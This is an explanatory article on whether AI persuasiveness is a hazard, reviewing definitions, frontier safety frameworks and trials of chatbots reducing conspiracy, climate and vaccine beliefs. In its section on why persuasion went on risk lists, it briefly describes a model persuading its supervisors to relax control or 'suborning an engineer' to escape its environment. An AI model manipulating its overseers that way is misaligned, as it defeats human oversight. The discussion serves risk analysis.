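# Beneficial AI persuasion and whether persuasiveness should count as a hazard

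## What does it mean to treat persuasiveness as a dangerous capability?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most of the systems involved are large language models, programs that learn from very large quantities of text and can converse on almost any subject. Psychologists and political scientists study them because one program can argue with many thousands of people at once and still answer each one individually. Some of the companies that build the models have a further reason to study persuasion, because they have listed it among abilities that could do severe harm, alongside helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

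Some of the best-known experiments test beneficial persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and on average their belief in the theory fell. The researchers had told the model to "very effectively persuade" each person to give the theory up. With the opposite instruction, the same set-up would measure how well the model can talk people into a conspiracy theory.

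The difficulty with treating persuasiveness as a danger is that a test that records only how far people's beliefs move does not distinguish moving them towards the truth from moving them away from it. If one model talks a person who is fairly sure the moon landings were fake some way out of that belief, and another talks a person who had no such doubts the same distance into it, both models get the same score. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study run largely at Google DeepMind, calls its measure "persuasive efficacy" and not "manipulative efficacy" because it counts any change in a person's beliefs or behaviour, whether the change followed fair arguments or manipulative tactics.

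### Four words that need separating

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note that some writers use "persuasion" to include force and threats, while others reserve it for influence by good reasons alone. They take a middle position, defining persuasion as an attempt to shape someone's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This definition covers both fair and unfair means, so a woman who talks a friend into joining a gym has persuaded him whether she gave him good reasons or lied.

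Rational persuasion is influence through relevant reasons and evidence that the person can scrutinise. The woman, knowing that her friend has high blood pressure, might show him research on exercise and blood pressure and leave him to check it. According to Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about the choice. If the woman makes remarks about her friend's body until he signs up out of shame, she has manipulated him, even if every remark was accurate. Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, as she would if she told him the first year was free when she knew it was not. Both Google teams treat deception as a type of manipulation. Not all manipulation is deception, because someone can exploit a person's emotions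 without causing a false belief.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client. A real conversation may contain both kinds of influence within a few sentences, so a tester often has to classify single tactics rather than whole conversations.

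The definitions also don't settle whether the person ends up better off. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who accepts good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The persuasion is rational, but the result is harmful. Conversely, flattery may lead a person to a belief that happens to be true.

### Capability and propensity

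AI evaluators distinguish persuasive capability from propensity. Persuasive capability is how far a system can move people's beliefs or behaviour when instructed to try. Propensity is how often it does something, such as playing on guilt or inventing a deadline, under given instructions. A model that almost never uses guilt when told to help the user may use it constantly when told to close a sale, so a propensity figure is of little use unless it is reported with the instructions the model was given.

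*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate tests for whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to apply them harmfully. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reasoning is that a model's harmless disposition offers little protection when a malicious user can direct it to cause harm.

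A capability test usually tells the model to persuade, so its result doesn't show how the model behaves with an ordinary user who has asked for a recipe or a second opinion. That behavior doesn't reliably show how persuasive the model can be, either. When Akbulut and colleagues measured both, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed.

### Why persuasion went on the lists

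Most large developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test their most advanced ("frontier") models for and what they do when they find one. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the core parts are capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose severe risk, procedures for detecting when a model reaches them, and plans for reducing the risk, with outside parties involved where appropriate. One argument for including persuasion was that it could be used for propaganda. Shevlane and colleagues listed skill at shaping people's beliefs, "even towards untrue beliefs", and at promoting chosen narratives. Another was that it could be used for fraud. OpenAI, which tracked persuasion as one of four risks in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), reasoned that a model only as persuasive as typical human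 writing would already help scammers, much as if they had hired a large and very cheap workforce. A sufficiently persuasive model might also talk the people who supervise it into relaxing their control. Shevlane and colleagues mention "suborning an engineer" as one way a model could break out of the environment its developers keep it in. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion outside its framework, and Google labels its own threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory.

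### How a persuasion trial works

Researchers use much the same kind of experiment to test for the benefits of AI persuasion and for its dangers. The conspiracy study is an example. Participants described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence they thought supported it. The AI condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). In the first experiment, the researchers then randomly assigned 60 per cent of participants to discuss their theory with the model, which argued against it, and 40 per cent to have a similarly structured conversation with it about a neutral topic. All of them knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds of exchange, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same statement again. The researchers contacted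 them after 10 days and after two months to ask for the same rating.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, including unmeasured traits such as stubbornness. If belief then falls further in one group than in the other, by more than chance would explain, the conversation is the likely cause.

The researchers need a control conversation because people seldom give exactly the same rating twice. The study kept only participants whose first rating was above the midpoint, and some of them will have given a higher number than they would on another day. Their second rating would tend to drift down even after an unrelated conversation. The researchers measure this drift in the control group and subtract it.

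Giving the control group an unrelated chat does not rule out every other explanation for the drop in conspiracy belief. People who have just received a polite, well-informed rebuttal may report weaker belief out of courtesy, or because the study's purpose is now fairly plain, and the control group feels no such pressure. But courtesy towards a chatbot is a poor explanation for answers given at the two-month follow-up. The later trial *Just the Facts* (2026) also found that the drop persisted when the researchers changed how they measured belief.

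Participants who miss a follow-up may be the ones who have returned to their old view. In the first conspiracy experiment, 14 per cent did not complete the follow-up, so Costello and colleagues reran the analysis on the pessimistic assumption that every missing person had gone back to their starting belief. A result that holds under this assumption is considerably more convincing than one based only on the people who stayed.

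The choice of control also affects what a trial measures. Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group static cards of information that favoured one side, so they measured how much a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading. That effect is probably smaller than it would be if the comparison group had an irrelevant chat instead. Two trials can report different effects for this reason alone, even if the models do not differ.

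### Points and percentages

Researchers report the change in belief either in points on the scale or as a percentage of the starting score, and the two are easy to confuse. A fall from 80 to 64 is 16 points, or 20 per cent. A fall from 60 to 44 is also 16 points, but it is about 27 per cent because the starting score was lower.

This matters most when someone compares persuasion in two directions. If an AI argues *for* a conspiracy theory and moves a sceptic from 20 to 36, that is again 16 points, but a rise of 80 per cent. In percentages, the AI looks four times as effective at spreading the theory as at refuting it, although both changes are 16 points, so such comparisons need to be in points.

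The control group has to come off as well. Say that the people who discussed their theory fell from 80 to 64 and that the people who talked about something else fell from 80 to 78. The effect of the persuasive conversation is then

(80 − 64) − (80 − 78) = 16 − 2 = 14 points,

which is 17.5 per cent of the starting belief and not 20. In practice researchers tend to use a regression that also adjusts for each person's first rating, but the idea is the same.

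Published figures can mix the two forms. For their first experiment, Costello and colleagues originally reported that belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and that this corresponded to a 21.43 per cent decrease in the treatment group, against 1.04 per cent in the control group. The 16.8 points are a difference between groups, but the 21.43 per cent is the treatment group's own fall, without the control group's fall subtracted. These numbers also predate a correction. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan announced that *Science* was alerting readers to inconsistencies in the published data. Costello and colleagues released corrected files in September 2026, in which the overall reduction across both experiments is still about 20 per cent.

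An average fall of 20 per cent could mean that one person in five changed their mind, or that everyone became somewhat less confident. If five people all start at 80, the average falls to 64 whether each of them drops to 64 or four do not move and the fifth drops to zero. In the first case nobody has given up the theory, since 64 is still on the believing side of the midpoint, but in the second case one person has abandoned it completely. An evaluator worried about rare but drastic effects would want to see the whole spread of changes as well as the mean.

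### Four things an assessment could target

Assessors judging whether a model's persuasiveness is a hazard must decide what to look for, and they have at least four options. A chatbot might, for example, talk a customer into moving her savings into a risky fund. To assess persuasive capability, they would measure how much money the chatbot can get people to move when someone sets it to try, whatever the fund is worth. To assess harmful outcomes, they would check whether the customer or anyone else ended up worse off. To assess deception, they would examine whether the chatbot deliberately gave her a false belief about the fund. To assess illegitimate influence, they would examine whether it persuaded her with figures she could check and think over or by playing on her fear of missing out. These assessments can differ, since an honest and carefully argued pitch can still lose her the money,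 and a dishonest one may make her richer.

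## Can talking to an AI durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories?

Before 2024, researchers had little evidence that anyone could talk committed believers out of a conspiracy theory. One common explanation for why people believe conspiracy theories is that the theories meet psychological needs, such as the need to feel in control of one's surroundings. The psychologists Karen Douglas, Robbie Sutton and Aleksandra Cichocka helped develop this explanation. If it is right, facts should make little difference, because people who want a theory to be true will find reasons to dismiss evidence against it.

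Costello and colleagues suspected that the facts offered to believers had not been good enough. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the sceptics who argue with them, and two people who think the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks may have quite different reasons. A standard rebuttal may never address the evidence that convinced a particular person. A language model can draw on information about almost every theory and respond to whatever the person brings up, so the researchers could use one to test whether better-targeted evidence would work.

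### The two experiments

The researchers recruited Americans through CloudResearch Connect, a service that pays people to take part in online studies, and set quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. In the first experiment, about 72 per cent of those who completed the opening questions counted as believing a conspiracy theory. Most of the others said they believed none or described something the AI did not classify as one.

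GPT-4 Turbo received each person's rating and written evidence before the conversation began, so its first message addressed that person's own reasons. Its messages often ran to several hundred words, with headings and lists. The model could not search the web. Participants in the control group talked with it about the American medical system, whether they preferred cats or dogs, or their experiences with firefighters.

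The 16.8-point effect in the first experiment could have been partly due to its opening task. Participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, and the list may have prompted some of them to claim a belief they hardly held. For the second experiment, Costello and colleagues dropped the list, reworded the question, and disabled pasting so that participants could not paste in answers written by a chatbot. The effect was smaller but still substantial, with belief falling 12.3 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Relative to its starting level, belief fell 19.4 per cent in the treatment group and 2.9 per cent in the control group. In a further sample from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents tend to pay less attention, the effect was 11 points.

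### What the correction changed

These point estimates come from the manuscript that *Science* accepted in 2024, and they may shift slightly. In June 2026 the journal issued an expression of concern, a warning attached to an article while the journal looks into a problem, without retracting it. According to Phelan, the analysis did not apply the screening criteria in the way the article described, and a code-merging error added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers had reported the problems to *Science* in May, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

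The accepted manuscript contains an inconsistency of this sort. It gives the second experiment's sample as 1,553 people, but its breakdown by gender adds up to only 1,407. The missing 146 are 9.4 per cent of 1,553, which is exactly the share of people whose theory the AI had summarised inaccurately. The researchers say they excluded those people, so the larger figure seems to include them by mistake.

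On 29 September 2026 Costello and colleagues released a corrected archive. After screening, it includes 748 people in the first experiment, down from 774, and 1,346 in the second. The primary analyses use the 2,044 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, whereas the 2024 abstract counted 2,190. The estimated reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent, but the archive's documentation does not restate the effects in points. A companion package contains the code, corrected figures and a detailed list of the changes, so outsiders can now rerun the analysis.

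*Science* does not appear to have published a formal correction by early October 2026. For now, the claim that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size rests on the authors' own reanalysis. There is some reason to accept it, because the original effects were large and, if the second experiment originally had 1,407 participants, neither sample shrank by much more than 4 per cent.

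### How many people stopped believing?

Everyone in the first experiment started above the midpoint of the belief scale. Of those who discussed their theory with the AI, 27.4 per cent ended below it, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The conversation therefore led roughly one believer in four to stop believing. The published figures imply that the treatment group's average fell from about 82 to about 65, which is still between "uncertain" (50) and "probably true" (75).

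Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, which is a fair objection, but other methods seem to reduce belief considerably less. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which fact-checking and alternative explanations modestly reduced belief. Costello and colleagues cite a pooled effect of 0.16 standard deviations across 273 estimates, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in their own two experiments.

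That comparison overstates the difference. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and everyone in these experiments started above 50, so their scores varied less than the general public's would. The standard deviation in the first experiment was only about 15 points. If it had been 30, the same 16.8-point effect would have been 0.56 standard deviations instead of 1.15. Some of the older studies also presented their arguments to randomly selected people, many of whom may have believed too little in conspiracy theories for their belief to fall much.

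The conversations had less effect on people for whom the theory mattered most. Among participants who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group (uncertainty range 0.3 to 11.4). Among people in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, it fell by 9.1 points. Belief in politically charged theories also fell, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 for theories about the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers sorted the theories into 12 types and found a significant fall in belief in all but one.

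People who trusted AI or institutions more changed their minds more, but the persuasion doesn't seem to depend on deferring to a machine seen as authoritative. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a later experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations reduced belief even when participants thought the AI was human.

### Did the change last?

Only the first experiment had follow-ups, so the evidence for durability comes from fewer than 800 people. The treatment group's average belief was within a point of its post-conversation level after 10 days and almost identical after two months. The margin of error at two months was a little over two points, so the data are compatible with a small rebound but not with the loss of most of a 17-point effect.

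This comparison depends on the people who completed the follow-ups. According to the 2024 figures, 631 participants completed the one at 10 days and 529 completed the one at two months. By two months, 32 per cent of the treatment group and 31 per cent of the control group had dropped out. The similar rates are reassuring, and the people who left the treatment group had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed, but we don't know what the people who dropped out believed at two months.

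In their pessimistic reanalysis, Costello and colleagues still found an effect of 12.7 points. But the 14 per cent of participants they counted as missing is much closer to the dropout rate at 10 days than at two months. Even if everyone missing at two months had relapsed completely, which is unlikely, a 17-point effect would still be about 11 or 12 points by rough arithmetic.

Ordinary fact-checks seem to wear off much faster. In eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election, researchers originally reported that 66 per cent of a fact-check's effect on beliefs remained after a week and 50 per cent after more than two weeks. A later list of corrections to their article, *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, lowers these figures to 48.9 per cent and 34.3 per cent, and the second is not statistically distinguishable from zero.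 The researchers followed six claims for more than two weeks, and only the correction of a remark attributed to Donald Trump about separating children from their families still had a detectable effect.

The two sets of experiments are hard to compare because they differ in several ways. The fact-check experiments did not recruit only people who already believed the claim, and they took place during an election campaign, when people may well have seen the same claims again after reading the correction. Few people see new arguments about the moon landing in a typical two months. Costello and colleagues did not give a comparison group a written rebuttal, so their study cannot show whether the conversation itself made the change last. It does show that the effect of a correction can last two months, which the election experiments on the whole did not.

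Even the two-month ratings could partly reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted. The same researchers asked the same question each time, so a participant who remembered the chatbot's purpose could have guessed which answer they hoped for. Asking about the theory in an apparently unrelated survey would have been a stronger test.

### Do the underlying needs remain?

Even after a lasting change of mind, the need that drew someone to a conspiracy theory might remain. If the theory gave them a feeling of control, arguing them out of it does not replace that feeling, and they may look for it elsewhere. Beliefs can also tie people to their community. Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, calls these "functional beliefs", according to Nautilus. A believer whose friends all share the theory may lose more by giving it up than by ignoring a good argument.

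The first experiment offers some evidence on whether people replaced the theory they had discussed with another. Participants rated the 15 well-known theories again after the conversation, and the researchers excluded any that matched the one the participant had discussed. Average belief in the rest fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. These changes were small partly because most participants did not believe most of the theories to begin with. For theories that participants believed at the start, the average rating fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group, and the groups still differed by 5.3 points after two months.

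Belief in the other theories went down, which counts against the idea that people simply swapped one theory for another, although some could have taken up a theory that was not on the list. The result is less informative about the needs themselves, because a person can rate 15 theories lower without feeling more in control or less dependent on fellow believers. Costello and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a role for needs and motivations in forming and maintaining conspiracy beliefs.

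A wider fall in conspiracy belief is also not obviously good if it extends to conspiracies that really happened. The questionnaire included three of these, among them the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control experiments. The treatment group became slightly better than the control group at telling true conspiracies from false ones, by 1.5 points. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so the researchers could not show that the spillover was confined to false theories.

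### What people said they would do

In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, participants who had discussed their theory reported stronger intentions than the control group to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted it (by about 0.39 standard deviations) and to ignore or argue against people who believed it (by 0.42). Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Few people had planned to protest before the experiment, so there was little room for a decline.

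People can easily report intentions they don't act on, and the attempt to measure an actual choice failed. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked whether the participant wanted to sign it, but many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. For example, for a participant who thought the government was concealing the existence of aliens, the model wrote a petition demanding more government transparency about aliens. Crowd workers rated 404 of the petitions, and a majority of raters judged only 199 to be against the theory. The researchers dropped the measure, so the study contains no direct evidence that the conversations changed anyone's behavior.

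### Was the AI telling the truth?

A persuasive debunking could still leave people misinformed if the model invented its evidence. Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main groups of theories. The fact-checker rated 127 claims as true, one as misleading and none as false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in them.

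This is encouraging, but 128 claims is a small sample. Even if the conversations had been chosen at random, finding no false claims among 128 would be compatible with a true error rate of around 2 per cent. At that rate, with ten claims per conversation, almost one conversation in five would contain a false claim. Checking claims one at a time also cannot show whether the model left out inconvenient evidence.

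The second experiment also offers a test of accuracy, because about 1.2 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that had really taken place, such as MK Ultra. The model had the same instruction to talk them out of it, but their belief rose by 6.5 points. That estimate comes from about 20 people and is far too uncertain to mean much by itself (interval −39 to 52), but the difference from participants with false theories was statistically significant.

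The effect also varied with how plausible the theory was. For the most implausible theories, about 30 per cent of the total, belief fell by 16.3 points more than in the control group. For a small group of more plausible theories, the fall was 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the view that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since a polite participant would presumably lower the rating whatever the theory was. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model may have argued less forcefully against theories with good evidence behind them.

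### Replications and volunteers

The best independent support comes from Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. The article gives no sample sizes or effects for them, so it is hard to judge how closely the results matched or whether the Dartmouth team checked that the reduction in belief lasted. Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun an article's analysis from its data and code before publication. Doing so might have exposed the dataset's faults nearly two years earlier.

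Most of the other experiments come from people involved in the original study. Rand, for example, co-authored trials on conspiracy theories about events that had just happened, which New Atlas describes in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. These trials help show how far the effect extends, but they are less useful as a check on the first team's methods.

Costello and colleagues also opened a public website where anyone can argue with the chatbot, called DebunkBot. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) covers the conversations of visitors who finished and allowed researchers to use their data. Of these visitors, 61 per cent became less certain of the theory they had described, 23 per cent did not change and 17 per cent became more certain. (The figures add up to more than 100 because of rounding.) The most common pair of before-and-after ratings was 100 per cent certainty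 both times, given by 9 per cent of visitors.

This is much weaker evidence than a second experiment would be, though Dollman describes it as replicating the original result. The website had no control group, so nobody can tell whether the 17 per cent who became more certain were reacting against the chatbot or moving the slider slightly differently the second time. Some visitors were probably joking. Others never believed the theory they typed in, and 6 per cent rated it at zero both before and after. The slider started at 50, so a visitor who clicked straight through would count as someone who was uncertain and did not change their mind.

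The website gives better evidence about who would choose to have such a conversation. Participants in the experiments took part for money and had passed a short writing test and an attention check. Visitors to the website were unpaid, and many probably came after reading news coverage of the study. Among those who gave their politics, 68 per cent were Democrats or leaned that way, and more visitors had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Dollman points out that these are the people least associated with conspiracy thinking. The AI judged that 44 per cent of the descriptions visitors wrote were not conspiracy theories.

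Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers will seek out a chatbot, and say it is unknown whether the effect would extend to people active in conspiracy groups. They suggest taking the conversation to believers. A search engine could answer conspiracy-related queries with an accurate summary and invite a reply, or AI accounts on social media could respond to people who post conspiracy theories. The 2024 experiments tested neither setting, and neither resembles a paid survey, where participants have agreed to stay until the end.

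## Does the benefit extend beyond long-standing conspiracy theories?

Many of the theories in the 2024 experiments were old, and a model arguing about the moon landings can draw on decades of published rebuttals. Researchers have since run similar trials on shootings that were only days old, antisemitic conspiracy theories, climate change and vaccination. These trials measure different outcomes, and changes in belief, changes in behaviour and better judgement without the chatbot's help each need separate evidence. For example, a mother may come to believe that a vaccine is safe but never book the appointment, or she may book it and still believe the next false rumour she reads.

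### Events that have just happened

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied conspiracy theories about two political shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They started collecting data three days after the first shooting and six days after the second. The participants were 472 American adults for the first and 1,042 for the second. An AI model had classed each participant's account of the event as conspiratorial or possibly conspiratorial. Half of the participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue them out of their theory. A quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event, and the other quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

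In the Trump experiment, the debunking conversation lowered participants' belief in their own theory by 7.0 points more than the pet debate did. In the Kirk experiment, the difference was 7.5 points. The conversation's advantage over the fact sheet was 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment. New Atlas repeats Cornell University's description of the chatbot as roughly five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is large and unstable because the fact sheet lowered belief by only about one point.

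Seven points is about half the effect in the 2024 experiments. The shortage of evidence about a recent event may explain some of the gap, and so may the choice of participants. Unlike the 2024 study, the Trump experiment included people the AI had classed as "maybe" conspiratorial. Their average rating was only 48.5 before the conversation, so for many of them it had little room to fall.

The evidence for an advantage over the fact sheet is also weaker than it looks. In the Trump experiment, 32 people abandoned the debunking conversation, compared with three for the pet debate and none for the fact sheet. The main analysis counts dropouts as not having changed their minds. In a stricter check, the researchers removed the most extreme results from the groups that had lost fewer people. The effect on people's own theories remained in the comparison with the pet debate, but the margin of error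 for the comparison with the fact sheet included zero.

Two other outcomes changed less. Trust in the official explanation rose by 5 points in the Kirk experiment relative to the pet debate, but did not rise significantly in the Trump experiment, when officials had hardly any explanation to offer. Support for political violence did not change in the Kirk experiment, but it was already about 12 out of 100 and had little room to fall.

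The researchers also tested whether the conversations made people more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, a second gunman hid on Trump's property, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about that incident. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying the truth would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk follow-up, about a month after the experiment, covered an attack on a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. Among 872 returning believers, the chatbot group's conspiracy belief about the attack was only 0.5 points lower than everyone else's, with an uncertainty range from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher.

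The Kirk group also scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that hidden groups control world events. When the researchers adjusted for who returned for the follow-up, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. I put more weight on the Kirk follow-up than on the Trump one because it had three times as many people and the researchers registered their analysis plan beforehand. Neither follow-up asked about the original theory, so nobody knows whether the seven-point fall lasted.

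### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old and bound up with prejudice, which might make them resistant to argument. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report on the Anti-Defamation League's website, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 American adults, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the chatbot. Each participant had rated at least one of six antisemitic theories as more likely true than false, as had about half of the people screened.

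One comparison group chatted with Claude about working from home. Another had the same chat and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message told participants what the researchers disapproved of without giving a counterargument, so its effect shows how much people lower their ratings just to please the researchers. The debunking conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the ordinary chat and by 9.3 points more than the chat with the warning. The wish to please therefore seems to explain less than half of the effect, although several rounds of argument may put more pressure on a person than one message does.

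About five weeks later, 896 participants rated their belief again. In the debunking group, average belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment and had since risen only to 70.3, so 80 per cent of the drop remained. The researchers' own estimate is lower, at 49 per cent, and comes from a regression that estimates how much of each person's immediate change persisted at the follow-up. Belief in the control group had also fallen over those weeks, which narrowed the gap between the groups. The 49 per cent is the more cautious estimate of the chatbot's effect, and the one to compare with other trials.

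The conversations did not significantly change how favourably participants as a whole felt towards Jews; the difference from the control group was about one point. Most participants did not feel unfavourable to begin with, but among the 266 who did, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group. At the follow-up, a direct comparison of the groups no longer showed a significant difference among these participants. The effect on belief was somewhat weaker among participants who believed most of the theories or disliked Jews most. Correcting a false belief may reduce the prejudice attached to it, but the evidence for a lasting reduction is weak.

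### Climate change

Researchers disagree about how well even ordinary corrections work on scientific subjects. In a meta-analysis of 75 studies, Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) reply in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this null result came from combining two different kinds of effect in one estimate.

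Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report the more encouraging climate trial in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, in which 1,947 people described their main reservation about climate change. The most common reservations were that climate change has natural causes (15 per cent), that the problem feels overwhelming (10 per cent) and that climate policies will hurt the economy (8 per cent). Only the first is plainly a factual error. A chatbot that talks someone out of feeling overwhelmed is encouraging them rather than correcting a false belief, so the average effect mixes two kinds of persuasion.

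A chatbot conversation about a person's own reservation about climate change substantially weakened it, while a standard message about the scientific consensus did not. Both had small effects on general attitudes to climate change. The chatbot increased people's willingness to make sacrifices and their donations to a climate charity more than the consensus message did. Donations are behaviour and not just stated opinion, though giving money during a survey is easy. After a month, 35 to 40 per cent of the chatbot's effect remained.

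*The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports weaker results from two ChatGPT experiments, with 949 and 333 participants. They became slightly less confident in their initial sceptical views and slightly more willing to act. General climate scepticism fell modestly in the second experiment, but this effect was inconsistent across the two experiments. Extending the conversation from three rounds to six made no difference. According to Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, the effect had disappeared after two weeks.

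The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In both, a short conversation did little to change a person's general outlook on climate change. Czarnek and colleagues found their large effects on the specific objection the chatbot had addressed, which is also where the conspiracy trials found theirs. The results on durability are harder to reconcile, because more than a third of the effect lasted in one set and none in the other. That difference matters a good deal to anyone planning a campaign.

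Remshard and colleagues ran a trial with 1,201 Americans who were already worried about the climate. Such people often misjudge which actions cut emissions most. Some participants asked a chatbot that was given climate data and told to personalise its advice. Others asked an ordinary chatbot, searched the web, or did nothing. Everyone then took a surprise test, ranking 14 actions by their effect on emissions.

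People who had used the specialised chatbot ranked the actions more accurately than people who had done nothing, by about 0.23 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who had searched the web was not statistically significant. When people simply rated each action as small, moderate or large, no group did better than another. The specialised chatbot strengthened intentions to take high-impact actions more than the web search did, but the statistical analysis found no sign that better knowledge was the reason. The chatbot may have motivated people more than a search would have, without teaching them much more.

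### Vaccination

The clearest case of a chatbot failing to beat an existing method is a study of vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were eligible for the vaccine but had not had it, or who did not know whether their eligible children had. On average, parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

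One group of parents saw no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words of their own government's HPV material. The other two groups spent at least three minutes with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given the parent's main reason against it in advance. One version wrote in the model's usual style, and the other kept to short conversational messages. The table gives the rise in intention to vaccinate, in points, compared with the parents who saw no message.

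| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, short messages | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

The chatbots immediately raised parents' intentions, but neither did better than a page of government text, and the one with short messages did significantly worse. By 45 days, only the government material still had a statistically significant effect. Sehgal and colleagues take this to mean that the written material's effect lasted longer, but at 45 days the chatbots and the government material differed by only two to three points, which was not statistically significant. Tailoring the argument to each parent brought no measurable advantage.

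None of the interventions significantly increased vaccination, but this result is inconclusive because only 82 parents reported a vaccination by day 45 and the trial had fewer participants than planned. The odds of vaccination in the usual-style chatbot group were 1.7 times those in the group with no message, with an uncertainty range from 0.9 to 3.3, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. Parents were also no more likely to click a link to book a vaccination or to donate to an immunisation charity.

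An earlier American trial had a more favourable result. According to Sehgal and colleagues, a chatbot based on GPT-4 raised parents' intentions more than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. However, parents spent much longer with the chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the conversation and how much from the extra time spent on the subject. They also measured intentions only in the same session.

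In *Human-AI dialogue research*, Rand, Pennycook and Costello list that trial, the study of unfolding events, and the climate trial by Czarnek and colleagues as their team's work. All three also co-wrote the antisemitism study. Most of the strong results in this field thus come from overlapping groups of researchers, and several of the weaker ones come from outside those groups. This need not reflect badly on anyone, since the outside teams often measured different outcomes and used tougher comparisons.

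The best evidence of changed behaviour comes from schools in China. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 school classes to two weeks of access to a vaccine chatbot or to the usual local vaccine promotion. Of the 2,671 parents of girls in the final analysis, 7.1 per cent in the chatbot classes booked or obtained a vaccination, compared with 1.8 per cent in the control classes. Nearly half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18 per cent of the control group.

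Neither parents' willingness to vaccinate nor their confidence in the vaccine improved relative to the control group. About three-quarters had been willing from the start. They asked the chatbot about side effects and eligibility, and often about cost, availability and how to make an appointment, so it may have helped willing parents act rather than changing anyone's mind. Sehgal and colleagues found nearly the reverse among reluctant parents, whose intentions shifted without a clear change in behaviour.

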